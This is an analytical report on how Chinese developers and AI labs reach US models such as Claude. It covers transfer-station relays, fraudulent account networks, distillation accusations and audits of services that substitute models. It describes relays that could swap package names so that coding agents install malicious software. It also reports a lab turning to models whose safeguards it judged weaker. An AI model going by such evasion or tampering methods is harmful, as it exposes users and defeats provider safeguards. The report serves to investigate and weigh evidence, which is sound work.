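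Anthropic provided better evidence in September, when it reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude for distillation. The vendors had obtained the transcripts from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. Anthropic added that proxy operators often save conversations without their users' knowledge or consent. 안 regards this as the proof that was missing in May. He discloses that he works as a market partner for MiniMax, which Anthropic also accused in the report.

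Anthropic's account, if it is right, shows only that logs have at least one buyer and some sellers. Anthropic gives no price, so it is unclear whether log sales fund the typical station's discount or are a sideline for a few stations. Still, when a programmer sends a company's code through a station, the operator can keep a copy, since nothing in the arrangement prevents it.

Operators can also change what they pass on. This matters more with an agent than with a chatbot, because an agent acts on the answer. If the model tells a coding agent to install a software package, the station can substitute the name of a malicious one, which the agent then installs on the programmer's computer with the programmer's permissions. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found intermediaries in actual use that tampered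 with such instructions or stole passwords and keys. This finding does not establish how many Chinese stations do so.

Some developers have responded by building a private relay for their own use, according to Qian. They no longer have to send their requests through a stranger, but they again need an account.

### When "Claude" may not be Claude

A customer who orders Anthropic's most expensive model sees only the reply and a model name. The station could have sent the request to a cheaper Claude model or a free Chinese one. Customers complain that models have been "dumbed down" (降智), usually after a difficult task goes wrong, but the model they ordered can also fail difficult tasks.

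*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic attempt to check. The team, mostly at the CISPA research centre in Germany, studied what it calls shadow APIs, which are services that sell indirect access to closed models, ignore the providers' regional limits and don't document where their supply comes from. OpenRouter, which discloses its routes, doesn't count as one.

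The researchers started with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences that had published their code, and identified 92 projects that used a language model's API. In 21 of these, the code called at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, which led to more projects and more services, and repeated this until they found nothing new. In total they found 17 services, used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places with restricted access, such as China. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four of the services had shut down by the time the team finished writing.

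The researchers ran performance tests on only three of the 17 services, between September and December 2025. They chose these three because they were popular, publicly accessible and sold all the models the researchers wanted to test. They tested eight models on each service: three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek. They did not test any Claude models. Qian and 안 both write that the researchers audited 17 services, which makes the results sound much broader than they are.

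The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and measures how far the answers are from those of known models. It picks the nearest model as the match, but a large distance is suspicious even when that model is the one advertised. To check the method, the team built six services, three that used the advertised model and three that substituted another. LLMmap was right 96% of the time. It wrongly flagged 3% of the cases without a substitution and missed 5% of the substitutions.

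Of the 24 combinations, 11 (45.83%) failed, and another three matched the right model at an unusually large distance. The failures differ a good deal in kind:

| Nearest match | Combinations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model sold | 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro on all three services |
| The model sold, at a large distance | 3 | GPT-5 mini on one service |
| Another model from the same company | 7 | DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, sold as its reasoning model |
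| Another company's model | 4 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, sold as GPT-4o mini |

Four of the seven mismatches within the same company look less like cheating, because the model supplied appeared to be newer or larger than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. The service may have been careless, or the fingerprint test may have failed to distinguish two related models. However, one service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash while apparently supplying the newer 2.5 Flash.

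The strongest case involves Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The service charged 9% more than OpenAI's price for GPT-4o mini, and its results in competition mathematics fell sharply. When the researchers tested Qwen directly, it scored 42.93% on graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the real GPT-4o mini, so a customer who tried only those questions would not have noticed the difference. In mathematics, Qwen scored 3.33% against 14.44%.

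The GPT-5 results are harder to believe. On two services, the fingerprint pointed to GLM-4-9B, another small open model. Yet these services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 in mathematics, much closer than expected for a model of that size. They may have used a stronger substitute that wasn't among LLMmap's references, or GPT-5 itself with altered settings. The services probably differed from the official one in some way, but the identification of GLM-4-9B is doubtful.

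The most quoted result is for Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's official API answered 83.82% correctly, while the three services averaged 36.95%, each within half a point of that average. On a legal reasoning test, the services scored 40 to 43 points below the official API.

The fingerprint correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, so these figures don't prove that stations swap models, although they are often cited as proof. Customers apparently got the right model but much worse answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. Shortened context or hidden changes to the prompt could also worsen the answers while leaving the fingerprint intact. The three services had almost the same score, which probably had a common cause, perhaps a shared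 supplier or the same faulty setting.

Across the 24 combinations, price relative to the official API had no detectable relation to the loss of accuracy, though with so few cases the audit could easily have missed a modest one. Some of the prices were also at or above the official rate, so the audit provides little evidence about stations that sell Claude at an 85% discount. Those stations have a stronger motive to substitute other models, but they may also have a cheap supply of genuine Claude access.

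Customers have begun to run their own checks. Zhang and colleagues found websites that test whether a service supplies the model it advertises, and sellers that display badges for passing. A pass covers only the requests in the test, and a station can start supplying a different model under the same name at any time.

Researchers measuring routed access therefore can't treat a sale of "Claude" as proof that the buyer reached Claude. Advertisements, price lists and sales on Taobao show that people want the model and will pay for something with its name. Some of their requests surely reach Anthropic, which has found such relays among its own accounts, but others may go to a Chinese model that the customer could have used for less money. The reverse can also happen. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly answered some of their own customers' requests with Claude.

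## How Chinese companies and AI labs reach US models

A large Chinese company has ways to reach US models that a programmer in Shanghai lacks, and each gets past a different check. The company can have a subsidiary abroad sign a contract, buy the model through a cloud company, or use a network of accounts that it runs itself or rents from someone else.

| Route | Who signs up | What it passes | Where it fails |
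|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary abroad | The subsidiary, in its own name | The location test, because its office and bank really are in a supported country | Anthropic's ownership test, and the location test if staff in China use the account |
| Cloud platform | The customer, with the cloud company | The model provider's own sign-up checks, which never take place | The ownership test, if the cloud company applies it |
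| Network of accounts | Invented people, or real ones whose details somebody stole | The location test and, for a while, the payment checks | Identity checks, and any comparison of the accounts with each other |

### Subsidiaries and expense claims

Trae, a coding tool that a ByteDance subsidiary runs from Singapore, immediately removed Claude in response to Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*. Trae is a public product, so anyone could check whether it offered Claude, but use inside a company is much harder to detect.

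In July 2026, ten months after the rule, the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were still getting around it. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises the allegations. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, had given employees corporate Claude accounts, which the employees reached through an intranet connected to Ant's Singapore entity. The requests would presumably have looked to Anthropic as if they came from a Singapore office.

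Five ByteDance employees said the company does not facilitate access to Claude, but this year began letting engineers expense personal subscriptions. The ownership test cannot be applied to these subscriptions because the customer on record is a private individual. The engineer still has to appear to be in a supported country, and The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* lists VPNs among the companies' workarounds.

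Testimony from five people is decent evidence of an expenses policy, since many staff would know about it. The Ant allegation is harder to judge because only Ant and Anthropic could check who used the accounts and from where. Il Sole 24 Ore also says that these methods break only Anthropic's terms of service, not US or Chinese rules. That is plausible for a contract signed in Singapore, but it understates the legal problem with VPNs, because China restricts unauthorised ones.

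### Buying the model from a cloud company

Amazon and Google also sell Claude through their cloud platforms. The customer signs with the cloud company, which takes the payment and keeps the account records. A Chinese firm's subsidiary may have rented servers from Amazon for years, in which case adding an AI model is a small change to its existing account.

Anthropic's rules cover this route too, but they depend on the cloud company to apply them well, and it may not want to question a good customer about its shareholders. The Financial Times listed cloud providers among the workarounds. Anthropic reports that proxy networks spread their accounts across its API and other companies' cloud platforms, but does not say what share goes through each.

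Aggregators, which sell access to many companies' models through a single API, create a similar gap. The model provider sees the aggregator's account but may learn little about the customer behind it.

### The accusations of February 2026

Chinese AI labs account for by far the largest documented use of the third route, networks of accounts. Anthropic published the first large figures on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers.

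DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total, with just over 150,000 exchanges. Moonshot had 3.4 million and MiniMax 13 million. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A coding agent that makes 200 requests per job would reach that number during its fourth job, so most of these accounts needn't have looked unusually busy.

The labs gained access through commercial proxy services, which are larger versions of the transfer stations that serve individual programmers. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't explain how these accounts relate to the 24,000 attributed to the labs. If they overlap, many of those 24,000 accounts also served ordinary people who wanted help with their code.

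According to Anthropic, the content and repetition of the requests exposed the labs. A single prompt asking for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which is valuable because a model learns more from worked solutions than from bare answers. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, which supplies the scores needed for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Other prompts had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that Chinese censors would accept.

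That pattern is evidence of distillation, but it doesn't identify the company responsible. For that, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, technical details attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. The grounds differ by lab:

- **DeepSeek:** the accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and details in the requests led to specific researchers at the lab.
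- **Moonshot:** details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The lab had used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to connect.
- **MiniMax:** request details and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

Tracing requests to named researchers would be strong evidence if Anthropic did it correctly. Switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours is weaker evidence, because individual programmers in China also rush to try each new model. It is stronger evidence when thousands of accounts switch together.

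None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI had made a similar accusation the same month. In written testimony to a US House committee, Mahmood cites an OpenAI memo that accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling OpenAI's models through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". OpenAI traced most of the activity to China and some to Russia, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). OpenAI's report makes Anthropic's more credible, although both companies compete with the labs they accuse.

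### The much larger figures of September

In the distillation chapter of its 10 September 2026 threat report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of the practice and gives totals for five. Those totals cover different periods, so the daily averages calculated from them below are a fairer comparison. The averages assume that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Accounts mentioned |
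|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 5,380, for one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | None |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | 273, for one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

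Alibaba's total is more than nine times the combined total of the three labs in February. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 per account, one every 100 seconds around the clock. At that rate, the average account made more exchanges in a day than the average account in the February case made in the whole campaign.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in a June letter to the Senate, according to Caixin Global. The September report describes two pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts and used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second, whose size Anthropic doesn't give. Some accounts also carried requests for DeepSeek and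 Xiaomi, so an account doesn't necessarily belong to one lab.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request, and Alibaba used the results to train versions 3.5 to 3.7 of its Qwen models. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering, such as building the systems on which it trains its own models.

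Around the beginning of July, in the middle of this campaign, Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to a report by The Information cited by The Decoder. The ban followed reports that the tool contained hidden code that could flag users in China. It doesn't contradict Anthropic's account, since a company can ban its employees from using a tool while its own software sends requests to the same model.

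Zhipu's case shows that the labs also chose between providers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic says Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker.

The two labs without totals used less direct methods. SenseTime bought logged conversations, which avoids every check because the buyer never sends Claude a request. It also used Claude to write the software for its distillation. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, so Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect training data. That is possible, but a transfer station run only for profit would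 probably offer the same models, because its customers can't easily get US models elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't name the shell company, so outsiders can't investigate its ownership.

### When Kimi's answer comes from Claude

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of answering their own customers with Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot's server forwarded questions that customers sent to Kimi, Moonshot's model, to Claude through a proxy account, then displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly kept at least some of these exchanges for training, so it collected the same kind of logs that other labs buy.

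DeepSeek was more selective, according to Anthropic. Many programmers use a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode but connect it to a different company's model. DeepSeek's software looked for signs of these tools in incoming requests, tagged the customers who used them, and passed some of those customers' requests to Claude Opus. The figure of 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days covers all the distillation that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in that time, so it doesn't show how many customers got an answer from Claude.

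Xiaomi did something similar but didn't deceive its customers about which model was answering. It saved their sessions with its own MiMo models and later ran them through Claude. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed the customers Claude's answers.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it could tell the difference, or how it knows the details of how DeepSeek tagged its customers. It can see the requests that reach Claude but not the screens of Moonshot's customers. One possible clue is that each request in a conversation normally includes the earlier answers, so if a customer replies to something Claude has just written, the customer must have seen it. The DeepSeek details are harder to explain, because the tagging took place on DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek's engineers may have used Claude to write that software, as SenseTime's did, in which case Anthropic could have read the code, but this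 is a guess.

The forwarded requests included surveillance data on one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and uploaded by a Kimi user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military. In another case, an IT worker using DeepSeek exposed live login details for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, both users gave a Chinese company sensitive data that then went to an American one. China's internet regulator is now investigating the two labs, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The operator of the proxy accounts could probably read the data too, if its service worked like an ordinary transfer station.

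Forwarding also makes it harder to say what counts as Chinese use. If the Russian worker's request reached Anthropic through an account in Tokyo, it would look Japanese, even though a Chinese lab sent it and the person who typed it was in Russia. Anthropic also says that many of the conversations DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent to Claude came through services commonly used in the United States and Europe, so some of the users may have been allowed to use Claude directly.

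### Singapore and Japan

The distillation chapter identifies exit countries in only one case. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. These requests made up little more than 1% of the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot. Anthropic doesn't say where the accounts behind the rest appeared to be.

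The relay averaged between five and six requests per account per day. Someone who asks Claude a few questions at work makes as many, so request volume alone would not have exposed these accounts.

This is good evidence that a Chinese lab used Singapore and Japan as exits on a large scale, but it can't be used to estimate how much Japanese or Singaporean use comes from China. Anthropic gives no split between the two countries and doesn't explain whether it judged location by IP address, billing details or something else. The chapter doesn't mention South Korea. The exit can also be outside Asia. In another case in the report, a fraud built on fake dating apps, most of the accounts were affiliated with proxy networks of Chinese origin, but the traffic exited through a proxy in the United States.

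### What the US agencies added

Two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies accuse six companies of distilling US models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai company missing from Anthropic's reports. They also list Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets, and describe distillation as the core of how these companies develop AI.

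Chinese companies combine several routes to US models. They use the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, transfer stations, and aggregators that strip out details about the user. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which saves money just as it does for transfer stations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread work across them. A central system chooses among models and routes, and automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. A provider that closes one route may therefore see less of this use on its own service while the same company continues through a cloud platform.

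The agencies are less careful about dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

The list for Moonshot has problems too. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 entries, but two are the same Google model under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. Another is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot could have run it on its own computers without a foreign account.

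A more important claim is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, had accused Moonshot of this on 22 July, less than a week after K3's release, according to am730. Anthropic's report offers little support for the claim. It mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, but the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's, and its account of Moonshot mainly concerns Opus. The government may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but for now the claim depends on the government's word.

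The advisory also says the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed the campaigns, and SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination.

The advisory is not fully independent of the companies' accusations either. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation, according to Caixin Global, and some of the advisory's details closely match Anthropic's February report, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. (Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, attributes the switch to Moonshot, but Anthropic names MiniMax.) Where the agencies and Anthropic agree, they may be relying on the same records.

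### Denials, and what outsiders can check

None of the six companies named in the advisory replied to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called Kratsios's accusation baseless in July, and in September he dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries, as summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

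The ministry's second argument is true but limited. Elon Musk acknowledged in court in April that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to *미 정부 사이버보안 권고문이 의미하는 것* (안, 2026). In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection. The letter defends the technique but doesn't address whether Alibaba or Moonshot used fraudulent accounts, which is the relevant question for routed access.

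Outsiders can check very little of this. For the dating-app fraud, Anthropic published domain names and an IP address that other investigators can look up. The distillation chapter gives no comparable details, such as a list of addresses or a sample of the accounts. Anthropic has some reason to withhold them, because the labs would learn which accounts it had found and how. The counts of accounts and exchanges, and the names attached to them, therefore depend on Anthropic's records and judgement.

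The models' answers offer only weak clues. Users have reported that Kimi sometimes calls itself Claude, but China-US Focus relays the explanation that the user's settings or prompt caused this. A model could also learn the name from text on the internet. The fingerprinting tests that researchers have run on transfer stations might detect Moonshot forwarding requests to Claude, but only if the test questions were among those it forwarded. Even then, a model trained on Claude's answers might resemble Claude closely enough to confuse the test.

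Some activity that looks like distillation may also not be distillation. 안 points out that a company sorting 100,000 internal documents with Claude produces almost the same call records as a lab collecting training data, so telling them apart requires reading the prompts. His work for MiniMax gives him an interest in making this point, but the point is fair. It applies less to Anthropic's strongest cases, because Anthropic did read prompts, and few ordinary businesses need Claude to write out its reasoning millions of times.

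A lawsuit could make the evidence public and let the accused labs challenge it, but the US companies have lobbied the government instead. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that this is because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to base a case on.

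## What scans and payment records show from outside

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts against its logs, but relays leave other evidence. A relay has to accept connections from customers, it exchanges data with addresses in China, and its operator has to get paid. Team Cymru, which monitors internet traffic for security purposes, and Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, published studies of such evidence in the autumn of 2026.

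### Searching for relay software

Servers open to the public will usually answer a scanner too. Scanning companies send a short request to each of the roughly four billion IPv4 addresses and save the replies. To find relays, a researcher can install a relay program, note what is distinctive about its replies, such as its login page, and search the saved replies for matches.

Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI...* that Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data. Of these, 9,456 ran a program called sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. The count later passed 80,000. Markovic doesn't explain the increase, but it seems to have happened within weeks, so a wider search is a more likely cause than a sevenfold rise in the number of relays.

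The total of 80,000 counts servers, so it is a poor guide to the number of businesses. A large station may run dozens of servers, while a programmer who shares a subscription with three friends may run one, and a scan doesn't show which is which. The total therefore doesn't confirm the similar estimate in press reports of tens of thousands of resellers in China.

There is good evidence that many people use sub2api commercially. The software includes billing for each user and a layer that turns subscriptions into API access. Its GitHub page lists 26 commercial sponsors. Markovic counts 15 that sell access to models through relays, seven that sell residential proxies, two that sell accounts, one that resells image and video generation, and one that runs a content delivery network for relays. Scott Fisher, an engineer at Team Cymru, calls all this "an entire ecosystem designed explicitly to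 break" the providers' terms. The sponsor list supports his description of the market around the software, but it doesn't show what any particular server is for.

About 87% of the relays in Team Cymru's first count ran sub2api, a program designed to split subscriptions, which fits the view that subscriptions are a major source of the relays' cheap access. But the count may favour that kind of relay. In it, sub2api and Claude Relay Service together account for all but 58 of the relays. By contrast, Matt Lenhard, whose investigation Willison summarised, found that almost every relay he looked at ran one-api or new-api, with one-api about four times as common. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that 11 of the 17 shadow APIs in the CISPA audit also run on one of those two.

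These results are compatible if the researchers studied different parts of the trade. Lenhard and the CISPA team started from services that advertise to customers, whereas a scan also finds unadvertised servers. A scan for one-api would probably find many more relays, but also many ordinary companies' servers. Censys, a commercial internet scanning company, found more than 294,000 addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools to the public, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Most of what such a search finds may have nothing to do with China.

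Team Cymru's first 10,867 relays were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so a model provider couldn't shut out most of them by blocking a few hosting companies. Neither Markovic nor Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, breaks the relays down by country, so their accounts don't show how many were in South Korea or Japan.

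Such a breakdown would be useful, but it wouldn't show the exit countries. A relay in Seoul can send requests through a residential proxy in Osaka, so that the model provider sees a Japanese IP address. The seven proxy sellers among sub2api's sponsors presumably expect relay operators to want this service.

### Who connects to the relays

A scan can find a relay but not its customers. To find the customers, Team Cymru used flow data. These records show which addresses exchanged traffic, when and how much, but not what the traffic contained. Routers produce them, and network operators use them to manage congestion and investigate attacks. Team Cymru describes its own collection as a view of traffic between networks that the company's clients don't own.

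The researchers looked closely at one cluster of relays on rented servers in the United States. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays there. Over eight days in late August, those addresses sent about 14 terabytes and received more than 7.

This is the best outside evidence that people in China use relays heavily. It measures connections, so it doesn't depend on what sellers claim or what Anthropic chooses to publish. It also shows that a relay needn't be close to China, which fits the finding that distance adds little to a user's wait.

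The number of people behind the 4,000 addresses is much less certain. A whole office may share one address, and a home connection may change its address several times in eight days. On average, each address sent about 440 megabytes a day. Someone typing questions would struggle to send one megabyte in that time, so software must have produced nearly all of the traffic. Some of the addresses may belong to other relays with their own customers. The figures also combine Hong Kong with the mainland.

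The volumes may be rough because busy routers commonly record only a sample of packets, and no company has records from every network. Markovic doesn't say whether the 14 terabytes was counted directly or estimated from a sample.

Cimpanu reports that, in another part of the study, Team Cymru analysed a sample of 100 servers from the first count and found that they relayed traffic mostly from China to large Western AI services. If the researchers drew the sample at random, it would be decent evidence about the other 10,000 or so, but Cimpanu doesn't say how they chose it. Cimpanu adds that such relays have other uses, including hiding the use of hacked accounts and powering "nudify" apps. Headlines saying that all 80,000 relays serve users in China go well beyond this evidence.

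Flow data also can't separate a relay operator's traffic from its customers' traffic. In a study of a different relay network, SecurityScorecard (2026) saw apparent attempts to guess the passwords of routers and cameras, but couldn't tell whether the operator or, more likely, a customer was responsible. Likewise, if a distillation campaign's requests and a student's homework questions go through the same relay to the same provider, the records show only their combined volume.

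### Does 58 to 1 mean distillation?

Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. That ratio is the most suggestive figure in the study, because such lopsided traffic looks automated and because the figure came out two weeks after the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory named transfer stations as a route for distillation.

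It was probably a machine, but the ratio doesn't suggest distillation. In the simplest kind of distillation, a lab sends a short question and collects a long worked answer. If each question had 500 tokens and each answer had 5,000, the lab would receive ten times as much text as it sent. Here, 58 times as much text was sent as received.

Coding agents produce this pattern in ordinary use. The model keeps no memory between requests, so at each step the agent normally sends the whole conversation again: its instructions, the files it has read, the results of every test and the model's earlier replies. Prompt caching saves the provider from processing all of that again, but the agent still has to send it.

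Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step the model replies with 300 tokens, perhaps a command to run, and the result adds another 1,700, so each request is 2,000 tokens longer than the last.

| Step | Tokens sent | Tokens received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 300 |
| 25 | 68,000 | 300 |
| 50 | 118,000 | 300 |
| All 50 steps | 3,450,000 | 15,000 |

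Over the whole job, the agent sends 230 tokens for every one it receives. At about four bytes a token, it uploads 13.8 megabytes and downloads 60 kilobytes.

The ratio in flow data would be lower, because providers usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it and add a label to each piece for the receiving software. The ratio falls to about 58 to 1 if the labels make the download four times as large, and to 23 to 1 if they make it ten times as large. These inputs are invented, so the close match at four times is not evidence on its own, but a ratio of this size is not unusual for a programmer's agent.

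The volume is also unremarkable. If the 81 gigabytes covers the same eight days, it amounts to about 43 such jobs per relay per day, which a dozen programmers could easily generate.

Another reason to distrust the ratio is that flow records normally count whole packets, including those that carry no text. A computer that receives data confirms its arrival, traditionally with one packet of about 52 bytes for every two full packets of 1,500 bytes. At that rate, the confirmations for 81 gigabytes of uploads would come to 1.4 gigabytes, which is the entire download that Team Cymru measured. Modern servers often confirm less frequently, so some of the 1.4 gigabytes was surely Claude's answers, but the totals don't show how much.

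None of this rules out distillation. A lab teaching its model to program would have Claude do coding jobs and save every step, which in flow data would look like someone using an agent for work. A lab that asks Claude to grade long answers also sends far more than it receives. According to Markovic, the volume Team Cymru saw could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but the researchers couldn't confirm distillation because they couldn't inspect the prompts or answers. The users ChinaTalk lists, from professors to hobbyists, would produce plenty of such traffic without any lab involved.

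The traffic on the other side of the relays is harder to explain. The addresses in China and Hong Kong sent only about twice as much as they received. If the relays passed every request to a model and every answer back, the ratio should be similar on both sides. If the 17 relays belong to the same cluster, as Markovic's account suggests, their 81 gigabytes is only about 0.6% of what came in from China.

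So most of the incoming traffic went elsewhere. Some presumably went to OpenAI, Google and other providers, and some may have reached Anthropic through residential proxies or other relays, which the records wouldn't show as direct traffic to Anthropic. Image and video generation could account for part of the large downloads. The rented servers may also do other work, such as running a VPN, so the 14 terabytes shouldn't be read as the volume of questions sent to US models.

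Team Cymru sells investigation services based on flow data, so it benefits if AI companies worry about relays. It has given the affected providers the addresses of the relays it found. Its commercial interest is more reason to doubt the language around the study than the counts, because another scanning company could repeat the search and publish a different number.

### Website visits and forum boasts

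Lenhard cites the traffic of the ten busiest relays he tracks as a sign that these aren't fringe operations. Website visits can support that claim, but they are a weak measure of how much people use the models. A customer may visit a relay's site once a month to add credit, while their coding tool sends thousands of requests a day without loading a page. A visitor may also be a reseller buying for hundreds of others.

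Some of the larger claims about the trade come from users of V2EX, a Chinese forum for programmers. One user, whom Lenhard quotes in translation, reported getting 20 terabytes of traffic on the first day online. Team Cymru measured only slightly more over eight days, counting traffic in both directions between 304 relays and all the Chinese and Hong Kong addresses connecting to them. The same user described distillation as an industry worth billions of yuan but declined to name any companies. Willison notes that the thread was the main source for Lenhard's article, so these claims remain rumour even when a security company repeats them on its website.

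### Following the cryptocurrency

Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of the 100 proxy services the company surveyed accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one US dollar).

A blockchain is a public ledger, so anyone who knows the address of a station's wallet can look up every payment into it. The ledger doesn't record who owns a wallet or where that person lives. Tracing companies infer these details from the wallet's other transactions, such as those with an exchange that mainly serves one country, so Chainalysis describes wallets as "suspected" Chinese-linked.

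The researchers then compared payments before and after the launch of major US models. In the days after a launch, payments from the suspected Chinese wallets rose by more than payments from all the wallets that used the services, according to *中 AI 기업들, 미국 AI 모델 우회 접근…가상자산 결제 암시장 확산*, a ZDNet Korea news report by 안 (2026), a different 안 from the columnist. This comparison is sensible because it allows for a general rush to try a new model. The larger rise supports the reports of Chinese programmers hurrying to test each release. It provides little evidence about distillation, and Chainalysis acknowledges that its data can't confirm the cause of the increase.

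Most of the paying wallets appeared to be in China, but 안 reports that Chainalysis also found some in Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. 안 doesn't give the number of wallets in any country. This is one of the few outside findings to include South Korea, but it concerns where the payer seems to be, and a station's exit country may be different. A wallet in Seoul could belong to a Korean student who wants cheap tokens, a Chinese engineer who lives there, or a company buying for staff in Shanghai.

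Neither 안 nor Chainalysis's own summary gives a total for the money involved. Any total would leave out a good deal, because 60 of the 100 services didn't take cryptocurrency and customers of the other 40 could often pay in yuan instead. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes how the resellers in Beijing's Haidian district take yuan over WeChat or Alipay. Those payments aren't recorded on a blockchain. They are also easier for most people in China, so customers who pay in cryptocurrency may be unusual.

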